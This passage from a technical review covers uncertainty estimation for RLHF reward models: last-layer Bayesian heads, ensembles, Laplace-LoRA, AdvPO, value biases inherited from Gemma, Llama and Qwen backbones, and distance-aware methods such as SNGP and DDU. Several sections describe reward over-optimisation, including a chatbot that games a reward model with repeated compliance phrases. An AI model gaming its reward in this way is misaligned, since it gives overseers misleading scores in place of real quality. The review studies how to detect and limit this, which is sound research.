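On the general-purpose Qwen 3 backbones, the Bayesian linear head and the head ensemble, which keep the backbone frozen, scored below the two methods that train their features. Switching to the Skywork backbones raised both accuracy and the share of predictions that were both confident and correct, and the frozen-feature methods gained the most. On the Skywork backbones, the Bayesian linear head led in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback.

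Larger backbones brought diminishing returns. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because the share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose.

The methods differed little in calibration. ECE was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, although the head ensemble's bound error rose sharply on the largest Qwen 3 backbone. The methods were similar partly because the researchers had already discarded poorly calibrated settings.

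The gain from the Skywork backbones suggests that developers can put much of the missing information into the features beforehand. In the toy model, a backbone trained on many comparisons about secrets might have a separate feature for secrecy. The features of a question about a secret would then change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and its error bar would rise from 0.10 to 1.00 without any change to the last-layer method.

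Dropout beat the frozen methods on general-purpose backbones without estimating the uncertainty in its features, which suggests that training the features was enough to help. The adapter ensemble may have beaten the frozen methods for the same reason.

*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern in audio. The head was TabPFN, a pretrained network that classifies new examples by reference to a table of labelled ones. The task was to classify recordings of spoken digits, and the backbone had been pretrained on very different data. With 20 labelled examples per digit, accuracy was 0.764 on frozen features and 0.948 after LoRA had adapted the backbone. With 20 or more examples per digit, the ECE was between 0.046 and 0.104 on frozen features and at most 0.020 after adaptation. Better features improved calibration as well as accuracy, though only on familiar kinds of recording.

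Even with better features, the error bar leaves out uncertainty about the features. The Bayesian linear head's curvature matrix H is computed from the comparisons used to fit the head, which number at most 273,000, and not from the 26 million pairs used to train the Skywork features.

RewardBench can't show how much that omission matters, because it doesn't separate out moral situations missing from the training data. Adapters and dropout also took too much compute to run on models above 4 billion weights, so nobody knows whether training the features would still have helped at 32 billion.

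### Adding uncertainty to the adapters

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model, which made some of the trained weights uncertain. They wanted to prevent over-optimisation, in which a chatbot finds answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. In an extreme example, a chatbot was asked to name a company that gives back to the community and produced a long string of repeated phrases about compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model gave this answer 7.1, while a larger model used as the standard of quality gave it −0.9.

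The larger "gold" model had 7 billion weights and also supplied the training labels. The reward model itself was a Pythia network with 70 million weights. For each of 1,000 prompts, a chatbot wrote N = 12,500 answers, and the researchers simulated best-of-n selection on random draws of n from them. If i is an answer's rank from the bottom by reward-model score, the expected gold score of the selected answer is

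Σᵢ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · goldᵢ

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n answers from N, and the fraction is the probability that answer i scores highest among the n drawn. Researchers can use the formula to evaluate every n from one set of answers.

With the plain reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace variance or standard deviation from each score gave considerably better results. The penalty grew with n, as expected if selection is reaching less familiar answers. An ensemble of reward models also clearly beat a single one, and applying Laplace-LoRA to every member improved it further.

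These results show that the error bars are useful, but not that they need to cover more than the last layer, because Yang and colleagues didn't run last-layer Laplace on the same reward model. Their test, like Zhai and colleagues' test on summaries, leaves out mistakes in the labels.

The combined method also leaves out some of the available uncertainty, because it ignores disagreement between the ensemble members. It assumes that the k members are independent and calculates the variance of their average as the sum of their Laplace variances divided by k². Suppose five members each have a Laplace variance of 1, and four score an answer at 0 while the fifth scores it at 4. The formula gives a variance of 0.2. Treating each member as equally likely to be right would give 1 + 2.56 = 3.56, where the 2.56 comes from their disagreement.

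Penalties of this kind remain in use. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts one in best-of-n selection on mathematics and reasoning problems. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the penalty should be. They imagine an adversary that may replace the predicted distribution of a score with a worse one, at a cost that rises with the size of the change. The resulting score is

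r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here β is the weight of the usual penalty for departing from the original chatbot, not the multiplier in *RewardUQ*. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β).

The formula applies to both ensembles and Bayesian last layers, but as Hahami and colleagues point out, its result is only as informative as the distribution used. In the earlier example, the head contributed a variance of 0.01, fine-tuning 0.04 and pretraining 0.20. With β = 0.1, the formula subtracts 0.05 from the score if σ² covers only the head, and 1.25 if it covers all three. An ensemble of five can sample more of this variance, but its estimate of σ² has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent. A last-layer method has no such sampling error, but the variance it calculates may be only a small part of the total.

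### Trusting the last layer during reinforcement learning

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that the last layer is the right place to look for uncertainty. They reason that pretraining on large amounts of text gives a language model general-purpose features, whereas the head learns only from the preference data and is therefore less reliable. They cite the experiments in which retraining the last layer removed a reliance on spurious correlations. They also cite Burns and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned a language model on noisy labels from a weaker model and found that a new head fitted to correct labels still performed well.

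Neither set of experiments shows that the features contain every distinction a new moral question might need.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theorem. For an infinitely wide network, with high probability,

|true score − predicted score| ≤ b√(zᵀM⁻¹z) + constant

M is λI plus the sum of zzᵀ over all answers in the training data, and b depends on the data and the required probability. The first term is the usual last-layer error bar. The constant is dropped because it is the same for every answer.

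In the proof, however, the constant is an upper bound on the effect of error in the backbone's weights. That effect varies between answers and can be near zero for a familiar answer and near the bound for a new one. In the earlier tanh model, the score's sensitivity to the weight on secrecy was 0 for the familiar answer and 0.79 for the new one. Dropping the constant therefore removes the feature uncertainty in dispute.

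The matrix M is also a problem because it adds up the features of individual answers instead of the differences between paired answers. Suppose 100 training pairs all concern secrets, with features (1, 1) for one answer and (0, 1) for the other. The second feature, secrecy, is the same in both answers, so the annotators' choices give no information about its weight. Under H, an answer with features (0, 1) therefore has an error bar of 1.0. Under M, the same answer has an error bar of 0.10, because every training answer with the secrecy feature shrinks it. The smaller error bar will be misleading if a later question requires a choice between keeping a secret and revealing it.

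The training method, AdvPO, trains the chatbot to do well under the worst head within the ellipsoid that M defines. The same head must score all answers, which makes AdvPO less pessimistic than a separate penalty on each answer. Suppose two answers differ from reference answers by (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any change in the weight on secrecy that lowers one score raises the other equally, so the average stays the same, whereas separate penalties would lower both scores.

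Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the last-layer error bars track over-optimisation. They used reward models with 7 billion weights and gold models with 13 billion. To provoke over-optimisation, they removed the penalty for departing from the original chatbot. The error bars generally widened as the reward model's scores drifted away from the gold scores. This is encouraging, but any quantity that grew steadily during training would show a similar correlation.

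They report that last-layer uncertainty tracked the drift better than an ensemble of three models with 3 billion weights each, especially on summaries of Reddit posts. That comparison matches the total number of weights, so each member of the ensemble was weaker. They also ran an ensemble of three 7-billion-weight models, but don't claim that the last-layer method beat it.

In a second experiment, they trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting chatbots' answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. The table gives the win and loss percentages of the first method named in each row, with ties left out.

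| Comparison | Assistant dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty on each answer v. no penalty | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| Last-layer penalty on each answer v. penalty from the 3-billion-weight ensemble | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
| AdvPO v. last-layer penalty on each answer | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| AdvPO v. no penalty, same reference answers | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO v. adapter ensemble | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |

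The samples were small: 200 dialogues and 100 Reddit posts. In the first row, 33.5 to 27.0 per cent means 67 wins to 54 losses, which could easily be chance. The large wins over the adapter ensemble don't isolate the value of last-layer uncertainty, because AdvPO also had good reference answers to learn from. The fourth row is a fairer test because both methods used those answers, and the advantage was smaller.

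AdvPO treats the features as certain, but Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the backbone as part of the reward model before computing uncertainty from its last layer. Their results, like those in *RewardUQ*, therefore indicate that last-layer uncertainty can work well on features trained for the task. Zhang and colleagues list the reliance on the last layer as a limitation and suggest that intermediate layers might give more accurate estimates.

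### Using the error bars to choose comparisons

Cercola and colleagues chose the last layer to save computation, and they use its error bars to decide which answers to compare next. Their method draws a head at random from the Laplace posterior and picks the answer that scores highest under it. It then picks a rival answer, using a setting α (unrelated to the α in the ranking score) to balance the rival's strength against its uncertainty. At α = 0 only uncertainty counts, and at α = 1 only strength does.

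They describe the backbone as frozen, but in the language experiment they trained the last two layers, about 6 million weights. Another reward model, PairRM, stood in for the human annotators.

| Training comparisons | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (mean of three runs) | 0.561 | 0.596 | 0.597 | 0.593 |
| 3,500 (one run) | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.635 |

The figures are accuracies on unseen comparisons, where guessing gives 0.5. Every version beat random selection, but seeking out uncertain rivals made no clear difference in the smaller experiment and did worst in the larger one. The baseline was slightly less accurate with two and a half times as much data, so differences of a few points between single runs probably mean little.

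The best evidence that uncertainty in the head can help choose comparisons comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). They put an ensemble of small heads on a backbone based on Gemma, a language model with 9 billion weights, and kept training the backbone as new comparisons arrived. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their system matched a standard one trained on 200,000. Several changes contributed, including continuous updates to the chatbot. But replacing the linear head with a single larger one did not help the versions without uncertainty estimates, so the shape of the heads alone doesn't explain the gain.

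Continued training can teach the backbone distinctions it lacked, but only from the comparisons it receives. If a secret has the same features as a familiar question, the system has no reason to request comparisons about it, so the comparisons that could teach the backbone to distinguish them would arrive only by chance.

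## Does the choice of pretrained model carry values into the features?

Developers choose a pretrained language model to build on before they collect any comparisons. Research on open reward models indicates that this choice affects which values the finished reward model scores highly. Training on the same comparisons reduces the difference between models with different starting points, but doesn't always remove it.

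### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A reward model can score any text as an answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for the best and worst answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each of ten highly ranked reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. A token is a word or word fragment, the unit in which language models read and write. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in models built on Gemma, Google's open family, and about 128,000 in models built on Meta's Llama 3.

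One developer had built reward models on both families. The Gemma-based one gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based one to "freedom".

Across all ten models, the base model alone explained about 27 per cent of the variance in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. When the researchers added developer, number of weights and RewardBench leaderboard position to the regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the base model was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. But the regression could hardly have separated base model from leaderboard position, because the three best-ranked models in the sample were all Gemma-based and the next six were all Llama-based.

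### Agency words and communion words

A second paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the difference between families more directly. It examined the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and communion, the forming of relationships ("love", "friends", "family"). The other covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

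The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, with small wording changes such as "of all time" instead of "ever". Scoring the whole vocabulary 54 times would have taken too much compute, so here they scored only the listed words and compared the median rank of each category.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If both groups were normally distributed, a random member of the higher group would score higher than a random member of the lower group about 61 per cent of the time.

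Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The difference is moderate and relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words. The sample is small, and two of the four Gemma-based models are successive versions of one product.

The results for the five moral concerns are harder to interpret. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. When asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both questions. This looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than a judgement that they name good things.

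### Tracing the difference to the language models

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models they were built from should have them too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The same pattern, including the reversal for the worst thing, appeared in both the purely pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions that developers usually build reward models from.

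The researchers also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the words on which the two language models differed most. In theory, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Inverting this formula lets us express the difference between any two language models as a reward. If p is Gemma's probability for an answer and q is Llama's, then log q − log p is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

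Used directly, this difference gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

If Llama gives a word a probability of 0.6 and Gemma gives it 0.3, its weighted score is 0.45 × 0.69 ≈ 0.31. A stray token with probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹² has a log difference 13 times as large, but its weighted score is about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

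"Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, ahead only of a pair of asterisks used for formatting. The search did not target agency or communion. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models. The gap generally grew with model size, so choosing a larger model doesn't seem to remove it.

### Training on identical comparisons

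Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons, training settings and LoRA adapters for each. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of the model and used it to score every token in its vocabulary.

In training on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints, as the Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" more highly and the Llama-based model came to score communion words such as "families" and "marriages" more highly. The ranks stabilised about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

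In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, the difference between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000. That figure is specific to two base models and one pair of values. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, the reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and a gap between Qwen and Llama remained even with the most data.

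A large gap also remained between two published reward models, one built on each model family, that were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a regularisation term that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text. This term may also preserve the backbone's leanings, so the case doesn't show that ordinary training would fail to close the gap with so much data.

The training results come from a single prompt with fixed random seeds, so they don't show how much two runs from the same base model would differ. That variation is the natural baseline for judging a difference between base models. Eisenstein and colleagues had such a baseline when they varied only the pretraining seed, but their models shared an architecture and a text corpus. Gemma and Llama also differ in size, tokens, pretraining text and instruction tuning, so the gap between them measures the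 combined effect of all these differences.

### Politeness and longer answers

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in chatbots, with a question like the one about the unwanted jumper. Someone has baked a cake and asks the speaker how it tasted. The model is given the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight phrases for the speaker to use.

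To interpret the choices, the researchers fitted a formula from research on human politeness:

U = ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre

The first term rewards a phrase for conveying the true opinion, the second for making the listener feel good, and the third for making the speaker appear to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The weights ω show how much importance a model gives each aim relative to the others.

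The experiment used eight chatbots, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen and Llama), two sets of preference data and two training methods. The chatbots changed most in the first quarter of training. One set of preference data pushed both base models towards informativeness, and the other pushed them towards kindness. But the Qwen-based chatbots gave more weight to informativeness than the Llama-based ones throughout training, and their profiles did not converge.

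Unlike the other measures, the balance that the speaker wants to project moved to about the same value in all four chatbots with reinforcement learning. With DPO, it still differed between the two base models. The four chatbots shared a reward model, which may explain the convergence. That reward model was built on Llama 3, so a chatbot built on Qwen can acquire leanings from another model family through its rewards.

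The evidence from full-length answers is more about familiarity than values. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers written by their own base model, even after accounting for the training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the scores of leading reward models also vary with how typical an answer's style is of particular language models. The preference for "love" or "freedom" could similarly be a preference for whatever answer is most likely under the base model. This possibility matters a good deal for the claim that the models hold different values, but hardly at all for uncertainty estimates, because the score depends on the backbone either way.

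Unusual test formats are another reason for caution. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of scenarios in which one was clearly more pleasant. Their accuracy was 42 to 59 per cent when each scenario appeared as the reply to a fixed yes/no question, and 69 to 79 per cent when the prompt contained a suitable instruction. Christian and colleagues varied their wording 54 times, but every version asked for a one-word answer about the best or worst thing. They cite earlier searches for longer answers as support, but the two- and three-token searches used a single Gemma-based model, so they provide no comparison between model families.

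### When the training data address a value directly

Two studies of chatbots suggest a larger role for later training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training. Fine-tuning largely determined the opinions the models expressed. On immigration, one set of examples raised the share of neutral answers from a small Llama model by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Another set barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

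Preference training on a standard dataset then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built comparisons between answers with clearly different values, preference training could change the models' opinions. This helps explain why 77,000 comparisons can leave a gap between Llama and Gemma. If few pairs set freedom against love, training probably won't do much to change how the backbone ranks the two.

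Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the data more systematically. They trained three base models on survey questions, mixing the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent. On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data, and the exaggeration depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the base model. On other questions, the models' opinions moved in the same direction but less, and levelled off when the mixture became lopsided.

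That study measured how strongly models exaggerate an imbalance, not how much different base models diverge, so it doesn't contradict Christian and colleagues. Together, the results suggest that training data can override inherited leanings on questions the data address, but have less influence on other questions. A developer most needs a reliable error bar on those other questions.

### What a last-layer error bar can report

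A Gemma backbone and a Llama backbone can lead to opposite rankings of love and freedom, each with a narrow last-layer error bar, just as the two feature maps gave different answers to the sister's question. Neither error bar reflects the disagreement between the backbones.

If the two words also differed on a feature that no comparison tested, the error bars would still be wide, and a developer would know not to trust the ranking. Christian and colleagues did not compute error bars, so their results don't show how often this happens. They show that the choice of features is a source of uncertainty about value scores, but not how much of that uncertainty last-layer error bars miss.

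To measure the effect of the pretrained model, researchers would need to fit a last-layer posterior on each of several frozen backbones, using the same comparisons. They could then count how often two backbones' scores differ by more than their error bars. The differences might be larger than Christian and colleagues found, because the adapters in that study could change the features during training, while frozen features stay fixed. But they might be smaller for full answers, which contain more information than single words.

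### Ensembles across model families

One remedy is to build reward models on several model families and count their disagreement as part of the uncertainty. According to *RewardUQ*, most reward-model ensembles vary only the random seed and sometimes the sample of comparisons. The paper also found that the backbone affected which uncertainty method did best. Varying the family takes much less compute than pretraining several models from scratch, because companies have already released the backbones. A developer could put a Bayesian last layer on each backbone and add the variance between backbones to the average variance within them.

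The reward models' scores need a common scale before they are combined in an ensemble. Otherwise, the model with the most widely spread scores would dominate. In the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, the models' average scores over shared tokens ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and their variances ranged from below 0.001 to 12.

Direct tests with trained reward models are rare. *BaseReward* (2025) reports an ensemble of models that judge both images and text, built on two backbones. Adding a third model, built on a Qwen 3 backbone, raised the average accuracy on text from 80.7 to 82.7. The third model was also trained only on text, so its training data, rather than its backbone, may explain the gain. The gain is also in accuracy, not in error bars.

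More evidence comes from language models that developers prompt to pick the better answer, without training them as reward models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly such judges' errors correlate. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. The table gives the results on 400 pairs from RewardBench.

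| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models from five families, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six frontier models and five open ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The three judges from different companies shared more errors than the three from Google. Some of those shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since the most accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Mixing strong and weak judges added more independent evidence than mixing companies did.

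Among the open models, belonging to the same family had no consistent effect on how many errors two models shared. On RewardBench, the errors one model made under two different prompts overlapped slightly less with each other than with other models' errors, while on UltraFeedback they overlapped more. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of judges from several providers amounted to only about 2.2 independent votes and did no better than its best member.

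These tests have reference answers, whereas there is no agreed right answer for how much to emphasize love over freedom. Model families could share most of their factual errors and still differ on values. But the amount of disagreement depends on which models are in the ensemble. Suppose that, on a common scale, a Gemma-based model scores love 0.4 above freedom, a Qwen-based model 0.6 above and a Llama-based model 0.4 below. The first two alone have a standard deviation of 0.1, and adding the third raises it to 0.43. The available families are not a random sample of the possible ones, so neither figure is a proper estimate of uncertainty over all backbones.

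Agreement between model families can still come from a shared error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an error all models make consistently produces no contradiction that would reveal it.

Disagreement is more informative, although it doesn't show which model is right. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested 12 language models on situations that force a choice between two values. Where the models disagreed strongly, all five OpenAI models broke the company's written rules for their behaviour in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where disagreement was low. In some of those cases, the rules may conflict or leave the choice open. Disagreement between model families in a reward-model ensemble could flag similar cases for people to decide. Averaging the ensemble's scores would instead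 settle each case with a compromise weighted by which companies happened to release a model.

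## Can the features themselves show that a situation is new?

Representation-level methods measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. They need only one trained model, whereas an ensemble across model families needs several. They can detect some new situations that a last-layer error bar misses, but not those whose features coincide with familiar ones. Also, the right judgement can be clear even in an unusual situation.

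### Measuring distance between features

The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance. A developer computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training features, and then, for a new feature vector z,

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ))

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how strongly features vary together. The formula uses the inverse of this matrix, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the training data hardly varied.

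Suppose that honesty and politeness each have mean 0 and variance 1 among the training answers, and a correlation of 0.9. An honest, polite answer has features (1, 1), so D² = (1 + 1 − 1.8)/0.19 ≈ 1.05 and D is about 1.0. An honest, rude answer has features (1, −1), so D² = (1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20 and D is about 4.5. The two answers are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. But if the training features follow a Gaussian, 59 per cent of training answers have a larger D than the polite answer, and only about one in 22,000 has a larger D than the rude one.

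The Mahalanobis distance can also detect the secret that the backbone represents faintly. Suppose training answers about feelings cluster around (1, 0), and the secrecy feature varies among them with a standard deviation of only 0.01. An answer with features (1, 0.05) is then five standard deviations from the mean, but its last-layer error bar is hardly larger than a familiar answer's.

The formula otherwise resembles the last-layer error bar, √(zᵀH⁻¹z). One difference is that H is a sum over training comparisons, while Σ is an average over training answers. More data of the same kind therefore shrinks the error bar but leaves the distance about the same.

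A single Gaussian fits badly if the training data form separate clusters. If half of the training answers lie near (−3, 0) and half near (3, 0), their mean is (0, 0), so an answer there has a distance of zero from the mean even though no training answer is near it. With a classifier, a developer can avoid this by computing a mean for each class and taking the distance to the closest one. Reward models have no classes, so the developer would have to find the clusters first. Another option is to measure the distance to the k-th nearest training example, which needs no assumption about the shape of the data but requires storing the training features.

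Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses a density instead of a distance. It fits one Gaussian per class to the features and sums them, weighted by how common each class is. A lower density at z means higher epistemic uncertainty.

### Output layers that grow uncertain with distance

Other methods build distance into the output layer. DUQ, the method that *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* introduced, gives each class c a centroid ψ_c. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, write its output for that class as

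K_c = exp(−‖W_c z − ψ_c‖² / 2nσ²)

where W_c is a learned matrix, n the number of coordinates in the centroid and σ a length scale. If the features differ from the centroid by σ per coordinate, the output is 0.61, and if they differ by 3σ it is 0.01. An ordinary classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, but DUQ can give a low value to every class at once.

SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, is closer to last-layer Laplace. It replaces the linear head with a Gaussian process, under which the scores of two inputs vary together according to

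k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ℓ sets how close two inputs must be for a judgement about one to inform the other. To approximate this kernel quickly, SNGP passes z through a large set of random cosine functions, then fits an ordinary Laplace approximation to a linear layer on the results. It is therefore still a last-layer approximation, but on transformed features. Unlike plain last-layer Laplace, SNGP also constrains the backbone to make the distances meaningful.

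The table compares the two heads in the toy model. The first error bar is the usual last-layer one after 100 comparisons about feelings. The second comes from a Gaussian process with ℓ = 0.5 and equals √(1 − k²), assuming the training data fix the score at (1, 0) almost exactly.

| Features | Linear head | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| (3, 0), the same feature but much stronger | 0.30 | 1.00 |
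| (0, 0.05), a faint secret and nothing else | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| (1, 0.05), a faint secret in a familiar setting | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0), a secret with the features of a familiar question | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The Gaussian process responds to the second and third cases because its uncertainty depends on distance from the data, whereas the linear head extends a trend along a tested feature indefinitely. The Gaussian process remains fairly confident in the fourth case and is completely confident in the fifth. Detecting that those two cases are new depends on whether the backbone keeps different inputs apart in feature space.

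### Keeping different inputs apart

Training gives a classifier no reason to keep information that doesn't help it to tell its classes apart. DUQ and SNGP try to prevent the loss by making distances between features reflect distances between inputs. For any two inputs x and x′, the feature map φ should satisfy

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from producing a large change in the features.

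DUQ encourages this by penalising the gradient with respect to the input when it is too large or too small, which adds a lot of computation. SNGP and DDU instead combine residual connections with spectral normalisation, which takes less computation. A layer with a residual connection outputs its input plus a correction, x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the layer's weights by their largest singular value, so the correction changes by at most c times as much as the input does, with c below 1. Two inputs at distance d then remain at least (1 − c)d apart, because the corrections can bring them closer by at most cd.

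This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the lower bound is 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth of the original distance, and the upper bound is about 58 times that distance. The inequality does not determine where in this range a particular pair of inputs falls.

Zhang, Das and Kumar argue that a small upper constant makes collapse worse. They cite a theorem that the outputs of such a function concentrate around their mean when the inputs are Gaussian. But dividing every feature by ten would produce the same concentration without changing the relative distances, so the theorem alone doesn't establish collapse. Their alternative compares an input's features with a set of learned reference vectors and trains those vectors to differ from one another.

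A more basic problem is which distance to preserve. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) point out that spectral normalisation preserves the ordinary distance between inputs, which means little for high-dimensional data such as images. The choice is harder still for moral questions in text. "She asked me to keep it secret" and "She never asked me to keep it secret" differ by one word but may call for opposite advice. A French translation of the first sentence shares almost no words with it but calls for the same advice.

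Other remedies don't depend on a distance between inputs. One trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features, to limit how much information the features lose. Another reads features from several layers, since earlier layers may retain details that the last one has dropped.

### How well the remedies worked

Postels and colleagues tested whether these methods remain useful as images gradually change. They trained networks on clean photographs and then added blur, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. They also tested driving scenes, where each network had to label every pixel. One set of scenes had artificial corruptions, and another came from a simulator that varied the time of day and the rain. Most of the methods don't produce probabilities, so the researchers couldn't use ECE. They instead measured how well uncertainty separated a network's mistakes from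 its correct predictions. The figures are AUROCs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street scenes, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Reconstruction and density | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
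| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse than the plain network everywhere, and worse than chance on simulated driving. Yet these methods were competitive at detecting images from other datasets. Both can be true because a network can classify a rainy scene correctly even when the scene's features are unusual. SNGP did better, which Postels and colleagues attribute to its uncertainty coming from its predictions, unlike that of the other distance-based methods. They report that it consistently beat the plain network, although the two performed almost equally well on simulated driving.

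Constraining the features didn't reliably help either. On rotated digits, only the reconstruction method clearly improved as the researchers strengthened the constraint.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) tested the constraints on easy and hard tasks. Distance preservation reduced feature collapse and improved OOD detection on digits and CIFAR-10. Most of the benefit came from the residual connections. Distance preservation brought no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue. The reconstruction penalty did not prevent collapse even in toy problems.

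Preserving distances also made the networks less accurate when the data changed. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task can introduce spurious correlations. For instance, a network that must preserve information about colour does worse at recognising digits when their colours change. Similarly, if a reward model is forced to preserve every difference between answers, irrelevant differences might affect its scores.

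Better pretraining had a larger effect. Charpentier and colleagues compared backbones for CIFAR-100 and averaged the AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the average from 0.800 to 0.902 for a Gaussian-process head, and from 0.858 to 0.891 for a method that estimates the density of the features. Pretraining on a tenth of CIFAR-100 instead lowered the averages to 0.724 and 0.785, so this weaker pretraining was worse than none. They also found that training the backbone and the uncertainty head together generally worked better than fitting the head to frozen features. Both findings agree with *RewardUQ*, where backbone quality largely determined how well frozen methods did.

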